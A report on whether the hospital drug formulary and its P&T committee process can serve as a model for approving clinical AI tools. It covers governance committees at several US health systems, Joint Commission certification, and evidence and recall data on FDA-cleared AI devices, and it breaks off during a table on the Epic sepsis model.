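# Approved lists for clinical AI in hospitals, judged by the drug formulary

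## What a drug formulary is, and why it is proposed for clinical AI

A drug formulary is a list of the drugs that clinicians in a hospital or health system may use, with rules for using them. A group of doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators, usually called the pharmacy and therapeutics (P&T) committee, considers how well a drug works, how safe it is and what it costs before adding it. Schiff, Galanter and colleagues (2012) note in *A Prescription for Improving Drug Formulary Decision Making* that almost every US hospital keeps some form of formulary, and that the World Health Organization encourages each hospital to set up a P&T committee. Some doctors and consultants now want hospitals to keep a similar list of clinical AI tools, software that uses machine learning to inform or record patient care.

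The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) defines a formulary as "a continually updated list of available medications and related information" in *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021). The related information is the larger part, and includes policies on how staff use the drugs, decision-support tools and treatment guidelines. A listing can also restrict a drug's use, for example to specialists or to one diagnosis. ASHP uses a separate term, "formulary system", for the continuing process by which an organisation picks its drugs and sets those policies.

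In *Lecture 2—What Is a Formulary, Anyway?*, Parrish (2018) draws on long service as a member and chair of P&T committees and gives antibiotics as an example. For preventing wound infections after bowel surgery, the formulary ranks the antibiotics and combinations most likely to work. The committee also considers which infections are common locally. Clinicians can still adapt treatment to the patient, and may add another antibiotic to the standard choice for someone with a history of smoking, alcohol abuse or cancer.

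### From recipe book to approved list

When pharmacists made most medicines themselves, a formulary was a book of formulas that standardised the names of natural substances and the recipes for combining them. Governments had little to do with it. Once factories took over production, hospitals that bought finished drugs no longer needed the recipes, but they had to choose among competing products. Parrish describes today's formulary as a subset of the mass-produced drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or its counterparts elsewhere have approved.

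Accounts differ on when American drug lists began. Ciccarello and colleagues trace them to the military of the Revolutionary War, and Parrish to the military of the 1940s. Both report that a minimum standard for hospitals called for formularies in the 1950s. In the 1960s hospitals began to let pharmacists supply a generic equivalent when doctors prescribed a brand name, provided the doctors had consented in advance. In 1965 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, made a formulary a condition of reimbursement, and the body that accredits hospitals began to require an active P&T committee.

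Even so, most formularies of the time were simply lists of what the pharmacy stocked. According to Ciccarello and colleagues, a literature on the clinical and economic value of well-designed formularies had emerged only by the 1980s, first from hospitals and soon afterwards from outpatient care. By then, hospitals had been required to keep formularies for about fifteen years. Because the requirement preceded this evidence, the formulary's long history does not by itself show that it works.

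Clinicians have not always liked formularies. Schiff and colleagues report two complaints. Some doctors object that a formulary limits their autonomy. Others think it should guide prescribing but has drifted towards saving money, with needless hurdles for doctors and patients.

### Authorisation, listing and payment

Before a drug reaches a hospital patient, separate bodies make three decisions about it. A regulator such as the FDA decides whether a company may sell it. The hospital's pharmacy and therapeutics (P&T) committee then decides whether to add it to its formulary. An insurer or a national health service decides whether to pay for it, and on what terms.

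A drug must meet more requirements to be listed on a formulary than to be authorised. Schiff and colleagues argue that whoever wants a drug listed should have to show that patients need it, rather than the committee having to give a reason for leaving it out. They drew up a checklist of 48 questions from the work of committees at two public teaching hospitals. Many of the questions concern the hospital more than the drug, such as whether the trials included patients like the hospital's own, what the drug does that those already stocked cannot, and what it will cost to switch patients from their current treatment. A regulator cannot answer these for each hospital. One objection is that this burden of proof amounts to a bias against new drugs. Schiff and colleagues reply that manufacturers already have a legal and ethical duty to produce evidence that their products are safe and effective.

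American insurers also call their lists of drugs formularies. A hospital's formulary governs which drugs staff give to inpatients, whereas an insurer's mostly covers pills and creams that patients collect from a pharmacy. A patient who wants a drug that isn't on the insurer's list may have to pay more, or the full price. Parrish describes how the companies that run these lists for insurers negotiate discounts with manufacturers, who expect a larger share of the market in return. Some countries link listing to payment, as Australia does with its Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme, a national list of medicines that the government subsidises. Below, "formulary" means the hospital's or health system's list unless the text says otherwise.

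### The kinds of clinical AI tool

Clinical AI is a looser category than drugs, and its tools do quite different jobs. Image readers, for example, analyse scans, slides or video. *The EM Physician's AI Stack*, by the physician Shuhan He (2026), lists radiology worklists among the AI already present in emergency departments. In these worklists, software sorts the queue of scans so that a radiologist sees the urgent ones sooner.

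A risk score uses the patient's record to estimate the chance of some event. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is well known for performing poorly. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care*, a 2023 article on FDA regulation, cites a finding that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

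AI scribes draft the clinical note from the conversation between clinician and patient. The NHS calls them ambient voice technology. In *The future, fast*, Jimenez describes DAX Copilot, a scribe used by staff in the children's emergency department at Michigan Medicine.

Finally, chatbots answer questions that clinicians type in. Some companies build them for medicine, such as OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers from the medical literature. Its chief medical officer, Travis Zack, argued on a podcast from the journal NEJM AI in May 2026 that good care depends on sound reasoning as well as correct answers. Many clinicians also have a general-purpose chatbot on their phones.

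Regulators cover this range unevenly. The FDA treats some medical software as a device, and grades it by how much its output matters to the clinical decision and how serious the patient's condition is. A manufacturer can get a plan of future changes approved in advance, then retrain its model within that plan without a new application. But many AI tools may fall outside the FDA's remit, and no regulator has evaluated general-purpose chatbots for advising on patient care, as Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*. So a committee reviewing AI tools will sometimes be the first independent body to look at a product, whereas a P&T committee starts with a drug the FDA has already approved.

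### Who proposes a formulary for AI, and what they ask for

The most direct proposal comes from surgeons, in a white paper of the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) that Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues published in June 2026. One of its recommendations is headed "Institutional AI formulary and oversight". The paper uses the phrase only in that heading and never defines it, so readers have to infer its meaning from the measures listed underneath.

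Hospital departments have traditionally chosen their own technology because they know their needs best. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that if departments choose AI tools the same way, nobody sees the risks across the whole organisation. They therefore want a governance committee that includes patients, clinicians and AI experts, and a chief health AI officer who would vet new tools, look after those already in use, monitor their performance and phase out the ones that do badly.

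The white paper borrows a second idea from pharmacy for the bedside, while the committee and the officer cover the whole hospital. Clinical pharmacists on hospital wards check that doctors are using drugs appropriately, and Hashimoto and colleagues suggest a comparable check on how clinicians use AI and what they do with its output. They take the comparison from an earlier article by Marwaha and others that called for a workforce of "physician-algorithm specialists". They also see merit in certifying clinicians for particular tools, and would require developers to build in limits on which patients a tool can be used for. Their example is a model trained on people with Crohn's disease. Even a fully certified clinician might use it on someone with ulcerative colitis, a closely related condition, and get a wrong answer.

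The American Medical Association's *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation* describes an incident that suggests why such limits matter. Shortly after a hospital switched on a tool that estimates the risk of death, a doctor opened a child's chart and saw a risk of 85%. The doctor knew from the child's condition that the figure was wrong. Nobody had tested the tool on children, and the hospital had forgotten to confine it to adult records. In a formulary's terms, the listing lacked a restriction. The doctor caught the error in this case, but we can't know from one anecdote how often that happens.

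Pharmacy is one proposed precedent for clinical AI, and medical specialties are another. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, argue for a new physician role in AI by citing radiology, pathology and clinical genetics, each of which began as a technical sideline and grew into a specialty with its own training. They favor such a role partly because AI models change as data accumulate and developers issue updates. A hospital could accept their argument for this expertise without keeping an approved list.

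People who run hospital software also draw the comparison with pharmacy, but their concern is removing tools. According to notes from a podcast by the software vendor SeamlessMD, featuring Hasan Ahmad, an informatics physician at Parkview, AI committees tend to act as a gate for new tools while nobody discusses removals, which pharmacy already considers for its formulary. Christopher Hutchins, a consultant who sells advice on AI readiness to health systems, gives more detail in the newsletter AI Health Pulse (2026). Hutchins proposes that hospitals find out, without threat of punishment, which tools their clinicians already use, and then approve some of them conditionally. The clinician would get an account on terms the hospital has negotiated, a written list of permitted and prohibited tasks, and a review date. Of these proposals, this is the closest to an actual formulary entry. Neither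 the newsletter nor the SAGES paper reports results from a hospital that has tried the model.

Some hospitals have begun the groundwork for such a list. Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are tackling the rise of ‘shadow AI’* reports that Cedars-Sinai, in Los Angeles, reviews each AI product against its own standards and is building a central registry of everything in use, including tools that predate the policy. ("Shadow AI" means tools that staff use without the institution's approval.) A registry of tools in use becomes comparable to a formulary once the hospital also decides which tools staff may use.

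Another proposal also compares AI to drugs but mainly concerns regulation. In *Bridging the gap in AI integration* (2024), Perrella, Bernardi and colleagues, who work in hospitals and the regional health administration around Naples, argue that AI "should be managed like a drug". They propose testing AI tools in phases modelled on drug trials, first in controlled environments, then for safety in small clinical settings, then for efficacy, and finally at large scale. Each tool would have a code in a classification like the one for medicines and a package leaflet stating its intended use and limits. A dedicated agency, perhaps within the European Medicines Agency, would oversee the system. A country could adopt all of these measures without its hospitals having approved lists. Similarly, after the FDA approves a drug, a hospital's P&T committee must still decide whether to add it to the formulary.

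Perrella and colleagues say there is a growing consensus for regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, but they cite no source for it. The idea of borrowing the phases of drug trials is older. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020), Park, Jackson and colleagues, all IBM employees, matched each phase to a kind of AI study, ending with surveillance after deployment.

Both articles acknowledge limits to the comparison with drugs. Perrella and colleagues observe that a drug's formula stays constant, while developers keep retraining a model after its release. A drug also acts on the body, whereas software acts through the person who reads its output. Park and colleagues conclude that evaluators cannot assess an AI tool apart from its users, and that the fair comparison is usually between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it.

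### What would have to be true for the model to carry over

Asking what makes each part of the formulary work for drugs is more useful than listing similarities and differences between drugs and AI tools, which can go on without settling anything. If the same condition holds for an AI tool, studies of drug formularies are a reasonable guide to what an AI list will do. If it doesn't, that part of the formulary should work less well for AI, in ways that can be predicted. For example, when a committee restricts an expensive drug to specialists, the hospital saves money because it buys less of the drug. If the hospital paid a flat fee regardless of how many patients received the drug, the same restriction would save nothing.

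Five conditions seem to matter most. They are inferred from how formularies operate, as none of the proposals above sets them out.

1. Evidence from elsewhere holds locally. A committee can rely on trials in other hospitals, because the drug will do much the same for its own patients.
2. Cost rises with the number of patients treated. Every course of a drug uses up stock, so narrower use means a smaller bill.
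3. The hospital controls supply. Inpatients get their drugs from the hospital's pharmacy, and a doctor who wants an unlisted one has to ask.
4. The product stays the same after listing. The tablet that the committee reviewed is the tablet that patients receive years later.
5. One product can be swapped cheaply for another. Where two drugs of a class do the same job, the hospital can stock one and bargain over the price.

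Drugs meet these conditions only roughly. Trial evidence does not always carry over, which is why the checklist of Schiff and colleagues includes questions about whether the trial patients resembled the hospital's own and about the extra visits and monitoring that a switch can bring. An antibiotic loses its effect as bacteria grow resistant, even though its formula stays the same, and Park and colleagues compare this to AI tools whose performance changes over time. The question is therefore whether an AI tool departs from each condition much further than drugs do. Even a clear departure supports only a prediction about AI lists until someone checks it against a hospital or health service that has kept one.

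## Who decides, and what has to go before the committee

Medicare still requires hospitals to keep a formulary. The federal rule on hospital pharmacies, *Condition of participation*, requires the medical staff to establish a formulary system "to assure quality pharmaceuticals at reasonable costs". The present section dates from 1986 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) and contains nothing more about formularies, so hospitals decide for themselves who sits on the committee, who may propose a drug and how the committee votes.

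### How a drug request moves through a hospital

The *Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* sets the committee's rules at UCSF Health, a large academic hospital system run by the University of California, San Francisco. The committee has 15 voting members, who serve two-year terms and meet for 85 minutes each month.

Any clinician at UCSF can ask the committee to add a drug, but a drug company's representative cannot. The clinician fills in a request form, names someone who will answer questions, and sends everything in at least two weeks before the meeting. The chair and secretary may reject a request without a review, for instance if the evidence is too thin or the FDA has not approved the product. The ASHP guidelines, by Ciccarello and colleagues, go further, recommending that the clinician start and complete the application without the manufacturer's involvement and disclose any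 financial ties to drug companies or insurers.

Next, someone, usually a pharmacist, writes a review of the drug. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend a standard format in which the writer cites evidence for each statement and labels opinion as opinion. Manufacturers also supply dossiers, which the guidelines advise committees to use "with the utmost caution". At UCSF, a formulary coordinator gathers the clinical and price information for committee members. Standing subcommittees on cancer drugs, antimicrobials, children's medicines and several other fields report to the full committee.

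UCSF's voting members declare their financial interests once a year. A member with a conflict may join the discussion after declaring it, but leaves for the deliberation and abstains from the vote. The doctor who championed the drug also leaves for the deliberation. Some other hospitals keep anyone with such financial ties off the committee, according to Ciccarello and colleagues.

Members vote electronically after the meeting and have at least three days to do so. A motion needs the approval of only a third of the committee, which on a plain reading means five votes. The result goes as a recommendation to the Executive Medical Board, which appoints the committee's members. ASHP also wants medical staff leaders to make the final decision on drug policies, and hospitals to have a way to appeal the committee's decisions.

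### Drug companies and the doctors who make requests

Some evidence supports the rules that keep companies away from the request form. In *Physicians' behavior and their interactions with drug companies*, Chren and Landefeld (1994) compared all 40 physicians at a university hospital who had asked for a formulary addition between January 1989 and October 1990 with 80 randomly chosen colleagues who had made no request. They surveyed all 120 about their dealings with drug companies, and 105 replied.

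The physicians who had made requests were more likely than their colleagues to have accepted company money for research, or for attending or speaking at a symposium (odds ratio 5.1, 95% confidence interval 2.0 to 13.2). The link was also specific to particular companies. Physicians who had met a company's representatives had 13.2 times the odds of requesting one of its drugs (4.8 to 36.3). For those who had taken the company's money, the odds ratio was 19.2, but the interval was so wide (2.3 to 156.9) that the size of that association is very uncertain.

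Chren and Landefeld also compared companies with one another. Physicians were more likely to request drugs from companies whose representatives they had met than from other companies, with an odds ratio of 4.9 (3.2 to 7.4). For companies whose money they had accepted, the ratio was only 1.7, and its interval started at 1.0, which would mean no difference. Some doctors may meet more salespeople and request more drugs simply because they are more active, but that doesn't explain why a doctor favours one company over another. The study can't establish whether the meeting or the preference came first, since a cardiologist who already likes a drug has good reasons to talk to its maker.

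Wazana's 2000 review, *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, also links meetings with representatives to formulary requests, but it summarizes earlier studies and adds no new test. Hospitals that restricted sales visits, which the industry calls detailing, provide better evidence about cause. *Association between academic medical center pharmaceutical detailing policies and physician prescribing* (2017) covers teaching hospitals in five states. Its researchers compared prescribing before and after each hospital adopted a policy, using similar physicians without a policy as controls.

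After centres brought in policies limiting drug companies' access, their doctors prescribed slightly fewer of the promoted drugs and more of the unpromoted drugs in the same classes, according to an analysis of 16.1 million prescriptions (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2017). Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centres with stringent policies, but at only one of the eight with weaker ones. So limiting companies' access does seem to alter what doctors prescribe, at least where the limits are strict. All of this research concerns the doctors who request and prescribe drugs, and it does not show whether committee members with conflicts of interest vote differently from the rest.

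### How an AI request moves through a hospital

University of Wisconsin Health (UW Health) set up a separate working group for each of its first AI tools (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*). After several of these, the hospital found that it needed someone to keep track of them all, so it created a Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee.

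A person who wants a new tool there fills in the first part of an intake form. The committee considers the proposed use and, if it wants to proceed, sets up a sub-committee for that tool. The sub-committee brings in the relevant clinicians and data scientists, completes the rest of the form and reports back. The hospital's checks include testing the tool on its own patients' data. By the time of the article, the committee had overseen ten deployments across nine applications, retired two tools and stopped one before clinicians used it.

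The committee's written rules cover predictive tools that affect clinical care, including those that forecast how long patients will stay or how many beds the hospital will need. They exclude models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a bill will be paid. The committee may also skip AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model and others have already measured its performance well. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that checks retinal images for diabetic eye disease.

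Under that last exclusion, FDA approval can help a tool skip the committee at UW Health, whereas the UCSF committee can refuse to consider a drug because the FDA hasn't approved it. Skipping the committee saves work, but it relies on the first condition set out earlier, that evidence from elsewhere holds locally.

At UC Davis Health, in Sacramento, a proposal goes through two rounds of questions. The first round covers whether the tool serves one of the organisation's stated goals, whether the staff it affects support it, and whether anyone will be able to tell if it worked. The Analytics Oversight Committee considers safety, accuracy, fairness and published evidence only after that round. Williams, Callcut and colleagues (2022) report in *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* that UC Davis Health had evaluated 20 models since March 2021 and approved 14, some on condition that a pilot succeeded. The committee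 sent 11 models to the hospital's data scientists for further analysis.

Williams and colleagues describe only two negative decisions, though those figures could suggest six rejections. The committee declined to proceed with one model because the people involved did not agree on it, and withdrew another over doubts about the fairness of its data. The paper does not explain what happened to at least four other models, which may have been waiting for a decision.

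Michigan Medicine's voting rule for AI tools is much stricter than UCSF's for drugs. Its *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* requires unanimous approval by the voting members present, who must represent at least six of nine departments or units. Before the vote, the co-chairs check whether the hospital or one of its existing vendors already has something similar. A new model then runs in the background for six months before the committee decides whether clinicians may use it. Drug committees have no equivalent step, because a hospital can compute a patient's risk score without showing it to anyone but has to give a drug to find out what it does.

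Clinical AI tools range from schedulers to cancer detectors, so giving them all the same review would waste effort. Staff at UChicago Medicine sort every submission by risk before evaluating it (Dyrda, 2026, *UChicago Medicine built a front door for every AI product*). The system's chief medical information officer, Cheng-Kai Kao, explains in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems plan for 'digital equity'* that the team checks a tool's accuracy and completeness, and adjusts the review to the risk of using it. Drug committees do this to a lesser extent. At UCSF, minor changes go on a "consent agenda" of items that the full committee isn't expected to discuss.

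AI committees also differ from the drug model in who supplies the paperwork. At UCI Health, in southern California, vendors complete a long questionnaire about privacy, bias and how their algorithm works, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* IT staff, data scientists and AI researchers check the answers before the proposal reaches the governance committee. Asking vendors is practical because often only they know how they trained the model, but it gives the seller a large part in an application that ASHP would have a clinician complete independently.

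The clinician's interests get less attention. None of UC Davis's published questions is about the requester's financial ties to a vendor, and Michigan's request steps don't include a declaration of interests. Academic hospitals also build some of their own models, so the person proposing a tool may be its inventor. If doctors respond to AI vendors as they do to drug companies, committees should ask for the same disclosures. This is an inference from the drug studies; the published accounts of these AI committees contain no data on requesters' contacts with vendors.

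### Tools that never reach the committee

A drug is a discrete, named item that somebody has to buy, store and order for a patient. UCSF uses these steps to enforce its formulary, by including only listed drugs in its automated dispensing cabinets and in the ready-made order sets in its electronic records. An unlisted drug can still reach a patient, but it is unlikely to do so unnoticed.

AI often arrives inside something the hospital already owns. The company that supplies the electronic record can add a prediction or drafting feature in a routine update. If there is no new purchase, nobody fills in a request and the committee never discusses the feature. Liao and colleagues are confident that their committee sees the tools that UW Health builds itself and any large deployment, and it usually sees products that vendors market as algorithms. But they acknowledge that it may be unaware of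 AI embedded in a broader product.

Some hospitals include embedded AI in the committee's remit. At the University of Iowa, UI Health Care's governance committee reviews AI added to existing tools as well as new tools. Michigan's charter exempts general IT systems without AI, which is sensible until a supplier adds AI to one of them. The product should then go before the committee, but the hospital will know this only if the supplier announces the change or a member of staff reports it.

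General-purpose chatbots are also difficult to list because they have so many uses. A committee can list a drug for one diagnosis, and even when doctors use it for others, the range of possible uses is fairly small. A chatbot can summarise a chart, suggest a diagnosis or translate a leaflet, and its performance on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another. Approving a chatbot therefore settles little unless the committee also specifies the tasks. Clinicians can also use one on their own phones, whatever the committee decides.

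Data on how many hospitals know which AI tools they are running are poor. The online guide *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* quotes a 2025 survey in which 84% of US health systems had some kind of AI steering committee, but only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI tools in clinical use. The survey came from CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals and so benefits if the gap looks wide. The 10% would exclude a hospital that keeps a careful spreadsheet, and a hospital with an automated inventory might still miss embedded tools. The survey suggests that committees are much more common than automated inventories, but it can't show what share of hospitals have a full list.

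### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, requires a drug committee but so far only recommends oversight of AI. In September 2025 it published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes technology companies. The two bodies ask each hospital to set up a formal structure for overseeing AI, put someone with technical expertise in charge, and update its board regularly. The structure should cover tools that the hospital buys or builds and AI embedded in other products.

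Before buying a tool, the hospital should ask the vendor how the tool was tested and whether the vendor would validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After the purchase, staff should monitor the tool, and check it more often if it informs clinical decisions than if it helps with paperwork. The guidance also covers privacy, data security, bias and staff training. Hospitals should report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation, so that others can learn from them. Patients should be told about AI that directly affects their care "when appropriate", which leaves each hospital to decide when that is.

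In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned this into a certification. The programme is voluntary and open to hospitals that the Joint Commission does not accredit, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Reviewers look at governance, data management, bias, monitoring, and training and transparency. They may check whether a hospital has written policies on permitted and prohibited uses of AI, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The Joint Commission does not certify individual tools, so a certificate shows patients that a hospital has a process for choosing AI but not whether it chose good tools.

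CHAI had released detailed playbooks the week before, developed with more than 100 healthcare organisations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The first certificate went to Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system. Its medical informatics chief told Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, that the system had been refining its AI governance for years. This shows that a well-prepared system can meet the standard, but it does little to test whether certification improves practice.

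In December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched its own accreditation programme, which will assess how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026), in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

### The cost to small hospitals

Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. In *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) doubt that many of these can do what the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend. A small community hospital tends to buy a finished product and trust the vendor's assurances, and it may have nobody able to audit an algorithm for bias. They note that even among all hospitals that use AI, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own data and only 44% had tested for bias.

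The Joint Commission's leaders told Olsen (2026), for *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, that they designed the certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. The guidance makes some concessions, since a hospital need not create a separate AI team, can use its existing safety and quality committees, and can arrange for vendors to help with monitoring. Training material from CHCANYS, which represents community health centres in New York State, suggests starting by naming one person to lead on AI.

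These concessions reduce the work of holding meetings more than the work of testing. A small hospital's drug committee can read the same published trials as a large one. But if an AI tool must be shown to work on local patients, the small hospital needs its own data and statisticians, and it has fewer patients to test on. Having the vendor do the testing is cheaper, but the hospital then depends on the vendor to report when its own product is failing.

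Hospitals will not lose their accreditation for falling short of the guidance, because the Joint Commission has not made it a requirement. But Palmieri and colleagues expect judges to consider the guidance when deciding what counts as reasonable care, and a doctor sued by a patient could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible for checking the tool. Courts might make allowances for a hospital's limited resources, but a small hospital can't rely on that.

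Palmieri and colleagues also question why thousands of organisations should each do this work. Hospitals can rely on state licensing bodies instead of assessing every doctor's competence from scratch, but no such body exists for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration favoured that approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. The worry is that a coalition with so many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and end up acting as a regulator.

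## Reviewing efficacy and safety

A drug committee rarely needs to run its own study, because others have already tested the drugs. A committee reviewing AI tools has much less evidence to read, and more reason to doubt that results from another hospital will hold in its own.

### What a drug review contains

Pharmacists call the written review that goes to the P&T committee a drug monograph. Ciccarello and colleagues want it to give the most weight to randomised trials and to meta-analyses that combine several trials. Weaker evidence is still useful. Case reports, for instance, can reveal a side effect too rare to appear in a trial of a few thousand people. Where nobody has published good data, the committee may turn to specialists, who sometimes know of unpublished results.

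The monograph also compares the drug with those already on the formulary. A drug with a new active ingredient gets a full review. If the committee agrees that a drug is as effective and safe as a listed one for the same use, a shorter review is enough and the choice depends largely on cost. The committee should also review whole classes of drugs at regular intervals, including the unlisted drugs in each class, and may then drop duplicates.

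Harms include more than side effects. The ASHP guidelines tell committees to consider whether a drug's name looks or sounds like another's, whether staff could make mistakes in preparing or dosing it, and whether it endangers the people who handle it. The FDA requires a special safety programme for some risky drugs, so the hospital has to check that it can comply.

The review should also settle the drug's place in therapy, meaning which patients should get it and whether they should try another treatment first. Ciccarello and colleagues advise hospitals to keep the formulary consistent with their treatment guidelines, so that doctors can normally order whatever the guidelines recommend. A recommendation to list a drug may come with restrictions or a plan for training staff.

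All this is advice, and ASHP gives no figures on how closely committees follow it. But drug committees usually have good evidence available, however they use it.

### Why trials from elsewhere are usually enough

Before the FDA approves a new drug, the manufacturer must provide "substantial evidence" that it is safe and effective. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, explain that this typically means large randomised trials whose main outcome the researchers chose in advance. These trials assign the drug to patients at random, so a clear difference between the groups is probably due to the drug.

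Randomisation doesn't guarantee the same result in another hospital. For that, the committee relies on the drug being the same everywhere and acting on human bodies, which differ less between hospitals than record-keeping, equipment or staffing do. If a drug prevented a third of strokes in a trial, the committee can often assume the same reduction locally and work out the benefit from the hospital's own stroke rate. A hospital whose patients have fewer strokes will therefore prevent fewer with the drug. This calculation gets harder when local patients are much older or sicker than those in the trial, and ASHP suggests expert panels to help.

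An AI tool's results depend more on local conditions than a drug's do. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that a model may perform differently where patients, scanners or clinical protocols differ from those its developers used. Results also depend on the tool's users, since a correct alert can help a patient in one hospital but not in another where nurses have learned to ignore it. For this reason, Park and colleagues want randomised trials of AI tools to measure whether clinicians trust the output too much, as well as whether patients do better.

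### The evidence behind authorised AI devices

In *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, Baser (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list as of 4 September 2026. About three-quarters of them (1,230) are for radiology. The FDA authorised 18 AI-enabled devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

Most of these devices have had much less testing than a new drug. Windecker and colleagues examined all 903 that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024, and 877 of them reached the market through the agency's 510(k) route. Under 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one, which doesn't necessarily require clinical testing. The older device may itself have had little testing.

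Windecker and colleagues reviewed the summaries that the FDA publishes for each device and found a clinical study for 505 devices (56%). For another 218 (24%), the manufacturer stated that it had done none, and for the remaining 180 they could not tell whether one had been done. The term "clinical study" is used loosely, since it can mean running the software on stored scans. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing data, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and only 12 were randomised. The summaries gave no design for the other 259.

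A committee would at least want to know a tool's sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Manufacturers reported sensitivity for 183 of the 505 devices and specificity for 176.

Of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 to a registered clinical trial. In 28 of those trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in for patients' health. Just three had a main outcome that directly affects patients' lives, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities.

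That count is probably too low. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and an automated search for device names, so they could have missed a trial that an independent group published under another name. But even ten times as many would be only about 2% of devices. A better objection is that some tools don't need such a trial. Software that measures the volume of an organ can be useful if it measures accurately, and nobody would expect to see its effect on death rates. This doesn't apply to tools that tell clinicians whom to treat, or how soon.

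The FDA may ask for more in future. Its January 2025 draft guidance recommends that manufacturers test AI devices at three or more US sites in different parts of the country. Baser still listed the guidance as a draft in September 2026.

### Early recalls

Some devices turn out to be faulty soon after they reach the market. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

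Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. This suggests a committee should be wary of a device without a clinical study.

A later analysis suggests the link is weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled. In the raw figures, recalls were again more common among devices with no clinical study (7.8%) than among those with one (2.6%). But Ren and colleagues also accounted for whether the software was built into equipment, which Lee and colleagues had not. Devices that combined software and hardware had more than four times the recall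 rate of software alone. After adjustment for this and other features, devices whose summaries left it unclear whether there had been a clinical study had a recall rate only 1.39 times that of devices with a study, and the interval (0.84 to 3.52) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

So a missing study is a reasonable warning sign, but the recall data can't show that a study would have caught the fault. Recalls are also a crude measure of safety, because they record only problems serious enough for a manufacturer to act on. A tool that works badly in one hospital may never be recalled.

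### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the clearest example of a tool whose earlier results did not hold up in later testing. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, outside researchers published a test in which it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

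Other hospitals got different results. Researchers often measure a model like this by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the Epic model, so the same model was no better than guessing in one study and fairly good in another. Some of this spread arose because researchers defined sepsis differently.

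The model also had a design problem, because it counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, although a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this and other criticisms. Each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, the new version was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

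In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 at four US health systems, across 227,091 patient visits. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site. They then calculated the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct.

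| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
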